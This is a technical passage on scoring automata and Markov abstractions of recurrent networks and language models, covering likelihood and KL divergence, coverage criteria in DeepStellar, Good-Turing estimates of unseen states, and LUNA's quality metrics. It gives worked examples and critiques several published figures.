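The query method had a lower word error rate than the spectral method on eight of the ten SPiCe languages, but n-grams had the lowest rate of all the methods on six, including those drawn from natural language. The conference abstract of *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* claims that the query method's scores are better than or equal to those of n-grams, which is not true for these six languages.

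The n-grams were larger and used more data than the query method's models. On SPiCe 4, the best n-gram had 186,601 table entries and used five million sampled strings, while the query method stopped at about 5,000 states. Both models are too large for a person to read. On the languages that need a long memory, the query method recovered the exact structure with four to nine states, while n-grams failed because no fixed window is long enough.

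### Likelihood, perplexity and KL divergence

Write $p$ for the network's probabilities and $q$ for the automaton's. The trace likelihood of a string $y=y_1\dots y_T$ is the probability $q(y)$ that the automaton gives to the whole string. Like the network's own $p(y)$, it is a product of step probabilities $q(y_t\mid y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the string before step $t$. In a deterministic automaton, each factor depends only on the current state. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-likelihood over strings from the network, $H(p,q)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log q(y)]$. Perplexity converts log-likelihood into a figure per symbol, and *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) gives the usual formula, which for an automaton $q$ is

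$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\log q(y)\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the automaton is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten symbols.

Perplexity cannot show by itself how close the automaton is to the network, because some of the uncertainty belongs to the network. KL divergence removes that part:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]=H(p,q)-H(p),$$

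where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the network's own output. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states this identity for language models in general. It implies that the automaton with the lowest cross-entropy also has the lowest KL divergence, since $H(p)$ is the same for every automaton.

An analyst can estimate KL by sampling strings from the network and averaging $\log p(y)-\log q(y)$. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that this log ratio can be negative for a single string, even though the true divergence is never negative. A small sample can therefore give a negative estimate.

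Since the probability of a string is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence between whole strings becomes a sum of expected divergences at each step:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* (Suresh, Roark and colleagues, 2021) regroups the sum by state, weighting each state's error by how often the network's strings reach it. An automaton can therefore have a low total even if it is badly wrong in a state that strings seldom reach. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) splits the total by state, symbol or transition to measure how well language models learn particular features of a known automaton. The same breakdown would be useful for extracted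 automata, because an analyst could look up the error for a state of interest.

For a small example, suppose that a network outputs *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1 at every step, and compare four one-state automata:

| Automaton's probability of *b* | Agreement on top symbol | KL per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.226 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.367 |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

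All four rank *a* above *b*, so each has a word error rate of 0 and an NDCG of 1, but their likelihoods are very different. A particular ten-symbol string with one *b* has probability $0.9^9\times 0.1$, or 0.039, under the automaton with the correct probabilities, and $0.6^9\times 0.4$, or 0.004, under the one that gives *b* probability 0.4. These two automata have perplexities of 1.38 and 1.74 on the network's output. Over 100 symbols, the expected log ratio of their likelihoods is 22.6, which corresponds to a factor of nearly seven billion.

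### Zero probabilities and the direction of KL

The automaton that gives *b* a probability of zero has an infinite KL divergence because a single *b* makes the likelihood of the whole string zero, however well the automaton predicts the other symbols. More generally, Suresh and colleagues state that the divergence is finite only if the automaton accepts every string the network can produce.

The divergence depends on which model comes first. In the earlier three-state example, the network moves from B to the unsafe state U once in 1,000 departures, while the estimated chain never does. For the next state after B, the divergence from the network to the chain is infinite. In the other direction it is about 0.001, because the expectation is then taken over the chain's moves, which never lead to U. An analyst who wants to know whether an abstraction leaves out some of the network's behaviour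 should therefore put the network first. The reverse direction is useful for finding behaviour that appears in the abstraction but not in the network.

The network's distribution can also contain zeros, because text-generation software often limits the choice to the $k$ most probable tokens and sets the probability of all others to zero. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, developed a method for learning automata under such limits and applied it to GPT-2, an early transformer language model. The limits change the distribution that the automaton should match, so a fidelity score is meaningful only if the generation settings are stated.

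The estimated divergence is infinite only if the test data contain the missing transition. A test set with 100 departures from B is as likely to lack that transition as the training set was, and if it does, the estimate is finite and small.

Most researchers avoid infinite values by smoothing, which gives some probability to events that never occurred in the data. Adding one to each count in the B row reduces the divergence from infinity to 0.007. But if the network never moved to the unsafe state U, and instead went to the common state A 95% of the time and otherwise stayed in B, the divergence would be 0.010. Both values are close to zero, and the network that reaches U has the slightly better one, so the score doesn't help distinguish the two networks.

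The score can also depend heavily on the choice of smoothing. In the two-symbol example, an automaton built from data without *b* gets a divergence of 0.367 with a minimum probability of one in a thousand, but 1.06 with a minimum of one in a million. A published likelihood for a smoothed model is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the minimum and the number of test steps that relied on it.

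### Missing transitions in natural language

Missing transitions are much more common in natural language, because most words are rare. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) built automata in which every word has its own transition table, with one row for each abstract state. Their QC dataset of news titles has 20,317 distinct words but only 205,927 words in total. They estimate from the typical distribution of word frequencies that about half of the distinct words appear no more than twice. With 40 abstract states, a word that appears twice can fill at most two of the 40 rows in its table.

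Wei and colleagues compared three ways to fill the empty rows. One leaves them at zero. Another makes every next state equally likely. In their own method, the automaton stays where it is with a fixed probability (0.7 in the main comparison) and otherwise follows the transitions seen for the same word in other states, with more weight on similar states. They scored each version by label agreement with the network:

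| Dataset | Zeros | Equal probabilities | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| QC | 26% | 60% | 80% |
| Toxic comments | 57% | 86% | 91% |

When empty rows are filled with zeros, the automaton's weights vanish before the end of most sentences, because most sentences contain a word whose row is empty. Two further changes, adding a fixed tendency to stay in the same state and training on extra sentences with some words replaced, raised agreement to 84% and 94%.

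The gain from 26% to 80% on QC came entirely from assumptions about how the network behaves in situations missing from the data. Those assumptions evidently work well for typical titles, since the labels mostly agree. They are much less reliable for an unusual word in an unusual state, where the network may react differently than it does in similar states. The overall score would be more useful alongside the agreement on sentences where the automaton had to use a filled row.

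### Fitting an automaton by minimizing KL divergence

Suresh and colleagues treat KL divergence as the quantity to minimize, not only as a score. They fix the automaton's states and transitions in advance and look for the best probabilities. If $c(x,s)$ is the expected number of times that the network outputs symbol $x$ while the automaton is in state $s$, the solution for an ordinary deterministic automaton is

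$$q(x\mid s)=\frac{c(x,s)}{\sum_{x'}c(x',s)}.$$

This is the usual ratio of counts, with expected counts in place of observed ones. Simple counting therefore gives the lowest divergence possible for a fixed set of states, up to sampling error.

One method estimates the expected counts for a recurrent network by sampling sentences. At each position, it adds the network's whole distribution over next words to the counts, not just the sampled word. A word that never appears in the samples still gets its small share, which handles zero counts better than adding an arbitrary constant. However, the method works only for states that the sampled sentences reach. It would also take a lot of computation for transitions between groups of hidden states, since an analyst would have to run the network on every possible next word to find out which group each one leads to.

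Suresh and colleagues tested the method on broadcast news, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 words. Their automaton had the structure of an n-gram model with two million entries. If it had no entry for a word after the current history, it fell back on a shorter history, so it never rejected a string.

| Model | Perplexity on test text |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 60.5 |
| n-gram automaton trained on the text | 144.4 |
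| Same structure, fitted to the network | 140.8 |
| Same structure, fitted to the test text | 121.1 |

The last row is the lowest perplexity this structure can reach on the test text with any choice of probabilities, assuming that the optimization found the best solution. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the network and this limit is about 82% of the gap between the network and the automaton fitted to the network. Most of the error therefore comes from the choice of states, and more samples would not remove it. With a much larger structure of 11 million entries, taken from the test text itself, the perplexity of the fitted automaton fell to 81.

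These perplexities measure each model's accuracy in predicting real news, not the automaton's fidelity to the network. To measure fidelity, one would sample text from the network and subtract the network's log-perplexity on that text from the automaton's.

### A language that no finite automaton can represent

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga et al., 2020) examines a case in which no choice of states is sufficient. Its networks read a string and output one number between 0 and 1. Likelihood does not apply because these numbers are not probabilities of strings, so the paper uses mean squared error instead. For networks trained to imitate random weighted automata, the mean squared error of one version of the method averaged $4.4\times10^{-4}$, which corresponds to a typical difference in output of about 0.02.

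Okudono and colleagues then trained a network on strings with parentheses. The correct output is 0 if the parentheses do not balance and $1-(1/2)^N$ if they do, where $N$ is the depth of the deepest nesting. A finite automaton cannot represent this function, because it would have to count open parentheses without limit. The automaton they extracted recognised balanced strings only to depth one, and a more thorough search increased this to depth two.

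They describe the structure of these automata but give no error figure, and an average error might not have revealed the limit. A balanced string of depth three has the value 0.875, so an automaton that outputs 0 for it has a squared error of 0.77. If one test string in 1,000 is of this kind, the mean rises by $7.7\times10^{-4}$, which is easy to notice. If only one in 100,000 is, the mean rises by less than $10^{-5}$, which is far too little to notice.

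### Likelihood of symbols and likelihood of state traces

The likelihoods above are mostly probabilities of symbols. Many Markov abstractions instead assign probabilities to sequences of abstract states. *LUNA*, for instance, uses the perplexity of these sequences as one of its scores. The formulas are the same, but the values cannot be compared across abstractions that group the hidden states differently.

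When perplexity is computed on symbols, every automaton has to predict the same strings, but when it is computed on state traces, the analyst's grouping of hidden states determines what the model has to predict. As with next-state agreement, putting all hidden states into one group gives a perfect score, here a perplexity of 1. If a network moves among four groups at random, each equally likely at every step, the correct chain has a perplexity of 4. Merging the groups into two pairs lowers the perplexity to 2, though the model has become less detailed and no more faithful.

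A simple control compares the chain with a model that uses the same groups but ignores the current state and predicts each group at its overall frequency. In this example, the two models have equal perplexity under either grouping, which correctly shows that the transitions contain no information. Alternatively, each abstract state can predict symbols, so that the score applies to the text again.

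### Likelihood scores for transformers

Recent work on transformers compares them with automata in both directions. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) trains neural language models on strings from 225 random probabilistic automata. The entropy of each automaton is known, so subtracting it from the model's cross-entropy gives an estimate of the KL divergence. When the automaton approximates the transformer instead, the transformer's exact entropy is not available, so researchers usually rely on sampling. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of a weighted automaton.

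*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) approximates transformers with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states, each of which outputs tokens with its own probabilities. It can be used to compute the probability that a text's continuation will meet some condition, such as containing a given word. This would be infeasible with the transformer because there are too many possible continuations.

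The standard version of the Markov model hardly responds to the text it continues. Yidou-Weng and colleagues fitted one to GPT2-large and gave it the phrase "they fired the coach after just one". When they replaced "coach" with "employee", its predictions for the next word barely changed, although "season" and "game" should become much less likely. They then used the transformer's hidden state to set the starting probabilities of the Markov model's states, the same kind of help that Dong and colleagues' automata had.

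This reduced perplexity by roughly 10–15% over whole continuations, but by 60% on the next token. The standard model's predictions were therefore much worse immediately after the prompt than its average over the continuation would suggest.

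## State coverage in DeepStellar's Markov chains of recurrent networks

Agreement and likelihood scores average over steps, so a state that the network rarely enters has little effect on them. Coverage scores count the states and transitions that appear at least once. The idea comes from software testing, where coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) applied it to Markov chains built from recurrent networks.

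### A chain built on a grid

Du and colleagues ran each trained network on its training data and recorded the hidden state at every step. They assigned each hidden state to a cell of the principal-component grid described earlier, which divides each of $k$ directions into $m$ intervals and so has $m^k$ cells. The abstract states are the cells that contain at least one recorded hidden state, and the transition probabilities are the usual ratios of counts.

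DeepStellar tests four networks. One is DeepSpeech 0.1.1, which turns speech into text and has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Dividing each of three directions into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells, and 193,284 recordings reached 595 of them. The other networks are a later version of DeepSpeech and two small networks, an LSTM and a GRU, that classify handwritten digits.

*DeepCruiser*, from the same group a year earlier, used the same grid but built a Markov decision process, in which each kind of input has its own transition probabilities. DeepStellar has a single probability for each transition, whatever the input.

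The grid cells all have the same width, wherever the hidden states lie. Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, argue that this loses patterns in the data and use K-means clusters instead. But unlike ordinary K-means, a grid can show that a new hidden state is unfamiliar, because it falls in an empty cell. Golshanrad and Faghih therefore add a maximum distance for clusters at the edge of the data and create a new state for any vector beyond it.

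### Five coverage criteria

Let $\hat S_M$ and $\hat\delta_M$ be the abstract states and transitions that occur in the training data, and $\hat S_T$ and $\hat\delta_T$ those that occur in a test set. Basic state coverage and basic transition coverage are the shares of known states and known transitions that the test set visits:

$$\text{BSCov}=\frac{|\hat S_T\cap\hat S_M|}{|\hat S_M|},\qquad \text{BTCov}=\frac{|\hat\delta_T\cap\hat\delta_M|}{|\hat\delta_M|}.$$

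The weighted versions give each state or transition a weight $w$:

$$\text{WSCov}=\frac{\sum_{s\in\hat S_T\cap\hat S_M}w(s)}{\sum_{s\in\hat S_M}w(s)},\qquad \text{WTCov}=\frac{\sum_{e\in\hat\delta_T\cap\hat\delta_M}w(e)}{\sum_{e\in\hat\delta_M}w(e)}.$$

The default weight of a state is the share of the training data's hidden states that fall in it. The paper gives the default weight of a transition as its probability given the state it starts from, but the published figures don't fit this definition. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1, so a test set that visits 68% of the states could hardly score much above 68% on transitions, yet Du and colleagues report 95.5% for such a test set. They probably weighted each transition by its share of all training transitions.

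The fifth criterion, n-step state boundary coverage, looks outside the known states. The distance between two cells is the number of grid steps between them, added up over the $k$ directions. If $B_n$ is the set of cells that the training data never reached but that lie within $n$ steps of a known state, then

$$n\text{-SBCov}=\frac{|\hat S_T\cap B_n|}{|B_n|}.$$

### Trace similarity

Du and colleagues also compare individual inputs. For inputs $x$ and $y$, they divide the number of states (or transitions) that the two traces share by the number that occur in either:

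$$\text{STSim}(x,y)=\frac{|\hat S_x\cap\hat S_y|}{|\hat S_x\cup\hat S_y|},\qquad \text{TTSim}(x,y)=\frac{|\hat\delta_x\cap\hat\delta_y|}{|\hat\delta_x\cup\hat\delta_y|}.$$

For example, the traces A, B, B, C and A, B, D share two of four states, so their state similarity is 0.5. They share only the transition from A to B, out of four, so their transition similarity is 0.25. Neither measure depends on how often a state or transition occurs, and only transition similarity reflects the order of the states. The traces A, B, C and A, C, B have a state similarity of 1 but a transition similarity of 0. For recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", Du and colleagues obtained a state similarity of 0.71 and a transition similarity of 0.64 on a coarse grid.

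DeepStellar uses these measures to detect adversarial inputs, as Dong and colleagues did with altered reviews. The detector compares the trace of a suspicious input with the traces of ordinary inputs that produce the same output. If the input is adversarial, its trace should be unlike the others. For an image that the network labels as a 7, the ordinary inputs are 50 training images with that label. For a recording, the detector feeds the network's transcript to a speech synthesiser and uses the resulting audio.

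The best AUROC was 0.89 for speech and 0.97 for digits. AUROC is not the share of correct decisions, although the abstract of *DeepStellar* reports the digits figure as "97% accuracy". Each figure is the best of 26 results, from 13 grids and two similarity measures, so both are probably somewhat optimistic.

The AUROC of state similarity depended heavily on the grid. For speech, it was 0.50 with two directions and five intervals, 0.89 with three and ten, and 0.50 again with three and 80. Nearly all recordings pass through the same few cells on the coarsest grid. On a very fine one, two recordings hardly ever share a cell, so every similarity is close to zero. *DeepCruiser* compared recordings with slightly altered copies of themselves on such a fine grid, with three directions and 100 intervals, and more than 85% of the pairs had a similarity of at most 0.1.

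### How coverage responds to adversarial inputs

Du and colleagues measured the coverage of 100 ordinary recordings, then added 1,100 adversarial versions of them. As a control, they replaced the adversarial versions with 1,100 that had mild changes, such as noise or a different speed. State coverage on three grids was as follows:

| Directions, intervals | Original 100 | With mild changes | With adversarial versions |
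|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 6, 10 | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6, 20 | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |

The control is important because adding recordings of any kind can raise coverage but never lower it. On the coarsest grid, the adversarial recordings added no more coverage than the mildly changed ones. On the finer grids, they added clearly more. Du and colleagues note that the transcripts of the adversarial recordings also contained more errors, which may explain part of the difference.

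The digit experiments lack this control. When Du and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images to 100 ordinary ones, the LSTM's state coverage rose from 54.6% to 81.8%, but adding 10,000 ordinary images might also have raised it a lot.

Boundary coverage never exceeded 1.5% for the LSTM or 0.2% for DeepSpeech. Adversarial inputs could still leave the known states often, because the score is the share of empty cells that they reach. There can be a great many empty cells, so a trace could spend half its steps in one of them and barely change the score.

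### Generating tests for coverage

Coverage can also guide a search for inputs on which the network fails. Du and colleagues started from 100 digits that the network classified correctly and repeatedly altered them in ways that should not change the label. If the network misclassified an altered image, they recorded a failure. If it was still right but the image reached a new state or transition, they kept the image as a starting point for further changes. Each search ran for six hours on a grid of three directions and ten intervals. For the LSTM, the averages over five runs were:

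| Search | State coverage | Transition coverage | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| DeepTest, guided by active neurons | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |

Both guided searches found far more failures than random search, but final coverage predicted the number of failures poorly. The two guided searches had the same state coverage, yet one found twice as many failures. Random search covered more transitions than the state-guided search but found about one fortieth as many failures.

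The advantage also varies between networks. On the GRU, the state-guided search found 69,777 failures and random search found 19,738, a ratio of 3.5, compared with 39 on the LSTM. All the failures were generated from just 100 images. The LSTM's best search produced an average of 876 failures per image, so many of them may be variants of the same weakness.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reviews coverage criteria that researchers have since developed for transformers and for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

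### Visiting known states and leaving them

All the criteria except boundary coverage measure how much of the known state space a test set visits. An analyst who relies on an abstraction usually has a different question, namely how often new inputs will take the network outside it. If $z_t$ is the network's abstract state at step $t$ of $N$ new steps, the leaving rate is

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[z_t\notin\hat S_M].$$

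State coverage and the leaving rate can vary independently. Suppose an abstraction has 600 states. A test set that visits 300 of them and never enters an unknown cell has a state coverage of 50% and a leaving rate of zero. A test set that visits all 600 but spends a tenth of its steps in unknown cells has a coverage of 100% and a leaving rate of 10%.

*DeepStellar* does not report leaving rates, but we can derive one from its weighted state coverage, which is the share of the training data's hidden states that fall in cells visited by the test set. If we built an abstraction on the same grid from the 100 ordinary test recordings instead of the training data, the training recordings would leave it at a rate of one minus that coverage.

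| Directions, intervals | Known states | Share visited by the 100 recordings | Leaving rate of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | 595 | 67.9% | 0.3% |
| 6, 10 | 65,550 | 13.7% | 18.9% |
| 6, 20 | 1,373,236 | 1.7% | 77.1% |

Every row uses the same network and recordings. Changing only the grid turns an abstraction that new inputs almost never leave into one that they leave on most steps. Coverage falls partly because 100 recordings cannot visit more states than they have steps in total.

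As with next-state agreement and perplexity, a single cell that contained everything would score perfectly and be useless. A very fine grid can reduce the chain to little more than a record of the training traces. With six directions and 40 intervals, the chain for the digit LSTM has 194,765 states and 213,978 transitions, or about 1.1 exits per state, so most states have only one exit, with probability 1.

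Grid size also affects comparisons of test generators. In *DeepCruiser*, 12 hours of guided testing raised state coverage from 26.1% to 43.2% on a grid with 553 states, and from 5.5% to 28.4% on a grid with 263,106. *DeepCruiser* reports these as increases of 66% and 416% and concludes that the method is more effective with a finer grid. The gains are 17 and 23 percentage points, so most of the difference between 66% and 416% comes from the finer grid's lower initial coverage.

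### Judging an abstraction by its estimates of robustness

One way to choose between abstractions is to test them on a quantity that does not depend on how the analyst groups the hidden states. In *Marble*, Du, Li and colleagues (2020) use robustness, defined as the probability that the network's output stays the same when a random synonym replaces one word. If the word "that" is equally likely to be replaced by "the", "that" or "this", and two of the three leave the output unchanged, its robustness is 2/3.

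The procedure first measures robustness directly by trying replacements in the training texts, then stores the average for each combination of abstract state and group of similar words. It starts with a single abstract state and splits a state in two wherever the direct measurements differ too much from the stored average, so that hidden states with similar robustness end up together. The result is a Markov decision process with separate transition probabilities for each word group.

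For an LSTM that classifies news titles, three error thresholds gave these models:

| Abstract states | Mean squared error on test data | Test transitions missing from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,158 | 0.04 | 45.3% |
| 864 | 0.05 | 41.1% |
| 447 | 0.07 | 33.3% |

The smaller models contain more of the transitions in the test data, but their robustness estimates are worse. An analyst who looked only at missing transitions would choose the last model. The share of missing transitions was 8% to 14% for toxic comments and 17% to 25% for film reviews. These rates are likely higher than they would be for a plain Markov chain, because a transition counts as missing if it is new for that word group. *Marble* does not specify whether a repeated transition in the test data counts once or every time it occurs.

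Du and colleagues also checked the estimates against actual attacks. Replacing the word with the lowest estimated robustness changed the network's output in 20.1% of attempts, compared with 11.7% for a random word and 4.2% for the word with the highest. The test used only 42 news titles because a competing method was too slow to process more, but the differences are large and match what the estimates predicted.

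### The Good-Turing estimate

An analyst can estimate the leaving rate before any new data arrive. The method goes back to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. If $n$ is the number of observations and $\phi_1$ the number of states seen exactly once, the estimated probability that the next observation is an unseen state is

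$$\hat M=\frac{\phi_1}{n}.$$

Suppose the traces used to build an abstraction contain 10,000 observations, and 40 states occur exactly once. The estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so about one new step in 250 should reach a state that the abstraction lacks.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why this works. If we remove one observation from the data and treat it as new, its state is missing from the remaining data only if that state occurred exactly once. Doing this for each of the 10,000 observations in turn gives 40 whose state is missing.

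The estimate is a total over all unseen states, so it could cover one state with a probability of 0.4% or thousands of much rarer ones. It does not measure whether any of them is dangerous. It also depends on the grid, since a coarse grid leaves few states that occur only once. It applies only to new inputs from the same source as the old ones.

Its precision is also limited. For independent observations, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound of $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$ on the chance that the true probability of an unseen state exceeds its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more. With 10,000 observations, the bound falls to 5% only when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.017, four times the estimate in the example. The true spread may be much smaller, but the bound doesn't show that.

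### Correlated steps

Successive steps of a trace are not independent, which usually makes the estimate too low. A network that enters an unusual state often stays there for several steps. The state then occurs several times in the data, so it does not count towards $\phi_1$, even though only one input reached it.

To show how large the error can be, Pananjady and colleagues use a chain that stays in its current state with probability $1-p$ and otherwise picks a state at random. With $p=0.1$, a million equally likely states and 10,000 steps, the chain makes about 1,000 random picks, so it visits about 1,000 states and misses 99.9% of the total probability. Only about a tenth of the visits last a single step, so about 100 states are seen exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the missed probability is 100/10,000, or 1%.

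Their correction ignores nearby steps when it checks whether a state occurs elsewhere:

$$\hat M_\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[X_i\ne X_j\text{ for every }j\text{ with }|i-j|\ge\tau\big],$$

where $X_i$ is the state at step $i$ and $\tau$ sets the width of the window. With $\tau=1$ this is the ordinary estimate. The window should be longer than the chain's mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps it takes to forget where it started. Pananjady and colleagues prove that the squared error then shrinks roughly as the mixing time divided by $n$. If a chain takes 50 steps to mix, 10,000 steps are worth about 200 independent observations.

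The choice of window matters more for some data than for others. In simulations of a chain with $p=0.5$, the error stayed large with a window of four and fell once the window reached eight. On the text of *A Tale of Two Cities*, where the states are words, all the tested windows performed about equally well.

Abstractions are usually built from many separate inputs, so it is natural to leave out a whole trace at a time. A step then counts as a surprise if its state occurs in no other trace. Suppose that, besides the 40 states seen once, the example contains 60 states that each occur five times, all within a single trace. Their 300 steps raise the estimate from 0.4% to 340/10,000, or 3.4%.

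### Unseen exits from known states

Transitions can be missing even when the probability of meeting a new state is very low. On the coarsest grid, only 0.3% of the training data's steps fall in states that the 100 DeepSpeech recordings never visited. But 4.5% of the training data's transitions are ones that the recordings never made, if the transition weights are shares of all training transitions, as they appear to be. Most of these transitions must run between two states that the recordings did visit.

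An analyst can apply the Good-Turing estimate to each state separately, dividing the number of exits seen exactly once by the number of departures from that state. This works reasonably well for a state with many different exits. It fails in the earlier three-state example, where the data contain 100 departures from B, 95 to A and 5 back to B. No exit occurs exactly once, so the estimated probability of an unseen exit is zero. The network's true probability of moving from B to the unsafe state U is 0.001, so the error is small, but the estimate misses the only transition that matters for safety.

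## Which scores predict usefulness in LUNA's models of large language models

Analysts score abstractions because they expect a better score to mean a more useful abstraction. Song and colleagues tested this expectation in *LUNA* (2023, revised 2024). They built abstractions of three language models under 180 settings, computed twelve quality metrics, and checked which metrics predicted success at detecting abnormal outputs.

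### Ten detection tasks

The language models were Alpaca-7b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-13b-Instruct. The settings differ in how many principal components they keep, whether they use a grid or clusters, and how many states they allow. Of the 180 settings, 45 produce ordinary Markov chains and 135 produce hidden Markov models, which add a second layer of states on top of the abstract ones.

Alpaca and Llama2 each had three tasks: recognising sentences rewritten in an unusual style, such as Shakespeare's, recognising adversarial texts, and recognising untrue answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often elicit misconceptions. CodeLlama had four, all of which involved recognising its mistakes in writing or summarising code.

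For detection, Song and colleagues assign numbers, which they call semantics, to parts of the abstraction. On the TruthfulQA and code tasks, each abstract state gets the average correctness of the training outputs that passed through it. On the style and adversarial tasks, each transition gets its probability. The detector averages these numbers along a new trace and flags the output if the average is low. For example, it flagged a model's answer that water vapour is denser than air because the average was 0.04.

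On the TruthfulQA and code tasks, this calculation does not use a Markov chain's transition probabilities. A lookup table with one number per abstract state would give the same result, as it would for many of Dong and colleagues' automata. Success on these six tasks is therefore evidence that the groups of hidden states are informative, but not that the transitions are right.

Song and colleagues measure success by ROC AUC, another name for AUROC. An ROC curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of abnormal outputs that a detector catches against the share of normal outputs that it flags by mistake. The AUC is the area under this curve. If a low score $S$ is a sign of trouble, it equals

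$$\text{AUC}=P(S_{\text{abnormal}}<S_{\text{normal}})+\tfrac12 P(S_{\text{abnormal}}=S_{\text{normal}}),$$

where the two outputs are drawn at random from their groups.

The mean AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across tasks, and the best single result was 0.90, for code written by CodeLlama. These figures are modest. If the scores of normal and abnormal outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.70 catches only about 18% of abnormal outputs when it wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, and a detector with an AUC of 0.90 catches about 57%.

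### Six metrics of the abstraction

In principle, six of the twelve metrics describe the abstraction without using the attached numbers. Let $S$ be the set of recorded hidden states and $\bar S$ the set of abstract states. Succinctness is the ratio $|\bar S|/|S|$, so a low value means strong compression. Song and colleagues note that an abstraction with a single state has the best possible succinctness but contains the least information.

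Coverage is defined in the opposite way to coverage in *DeepStellar*, as the share of unseen states:

$$\text{COV}=\frac{|\bar S_{\text{unseen}}|}{|\bar S|}.$$

A lower score is better. For a grid, a hidden state counts as unseen only if it falls outside the whole grid. A state that falls in an empty cell inside the grid does not count, although it is just as unfamiliar. For clusters, a hidden state is unseen if it lies farther from the centres than a maximum distance taken from the training data. The printed formula then divides a number of hidden states by a number of clusters, so the result can exceed 1.

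Sensitivity is the share of test hidden states that move to a different abstract state after a small change:

$$\text{SEN}=\frac{|\{s\in S_{\text{test}}:\bar s\ne\bar s',\ \|s-s'\|<\epsilon\}|}{|S_{\text{test}}|},$$

where $s'$ is the altered version of $s$. The sink-state metric counts abstract states that the chain never leaves, because their only transition leads back to themselves with probability 1.

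Stationary-distribution entropy measures how unpredictable the chain is in the long run. If $\pi_i$ is the share of time that the chain eventually spends in state $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$, it is

$$\text{SDE}=-\sum_i\pi_i\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

Song and colleagues score a chain by how far its entropy is, in either direction, from the midpoint between two bounds. One bound is the entropy of a chain that stays in its current state 95% of the time, and the other is that of a chain that moves at random. For 200 states, the midpoint is about 2.9 if the stable chain spreads its remaining 5% evenly, which is as unpredictable as a choice among 18 equally likely next states at every step. This target does not depend on the language model, so if the model's real traces are highly predictable, an accurate chain is far from the midpoint and gets a poor score.

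The sixth metric is perplexity, calculated from the probabilities of the moves in a state trace. Song and colleagues say they use the difference, as a KL divergence, between the perplexity of normal and abnormal data. Perplexity on normal held-out traces alone would be a reasonable measure of fit.

### Six metrics of the attached numbers

The other six metrics concern the numbers attached to states and transitions. Let $\theta(\tau)$ be the true value for a test trace or part of one, and $\bar\theta(\bar\tau)$ the value that the abstraction gives it. The printed formula for preciseness is

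$$\text{PRE}=\text{mean}\big\{\theta(\tau)-\mathbb{E}[\bar\theta(\bar\tau)]\big\}.$$

This is an average error, yet Song and colleagues state that higher is better. Positive and negative errors also cancel. Suppose an abstract state contains ten steps from correct answers, with value 1, and ten from wrong answers, with value 0. The state gets the value 0.5, so half the errors are 0.5 and half are −0.5, and their mean is zero. The mean error is zero in every state on the training data, whatever the grouping, because each state's value is the average of its members' values. It would also be close to zero on test data from the same source. Song and colleagues presumably computed something else, such as the size of the error with the scale reversed.

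Semantics entropy is $-\sum_i\theta(\tau_i)\log\theta(\tau_i)$, which LUNA again records as a distance from a midpoint. Surprise level compares the probability that a state is good before and after accounting for the next state being good. Three trend metrics follow the values along a trace. One of them, the instant value trend, is the smallest distance between any step's value and a target, which is 1 for normal traces and 0 for abnormal ones.

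### How the metrics correlated with detection

For each task, Song and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric and AUC across the settings. A Pearson correlation is 1 or −1 if two quantities lie exactly on a rising or falling line, and near 0 if they have no linear relation. The table gives the range over the ten tasks:

| Metric | Lowest correlation with AUC | Highest correlation with AUC |
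|---|---|---|
| Succinctness | −0.38 | 0.48 |
| Coverage (unseen share) | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| Sink states | −0.20 | 0.64 |
| Stationary-distribution entropy | −0.44 | 0.56 |
| Perplexity | −0.08 | 0.90 |
| Preciseness | 0.81 | 1.00 |
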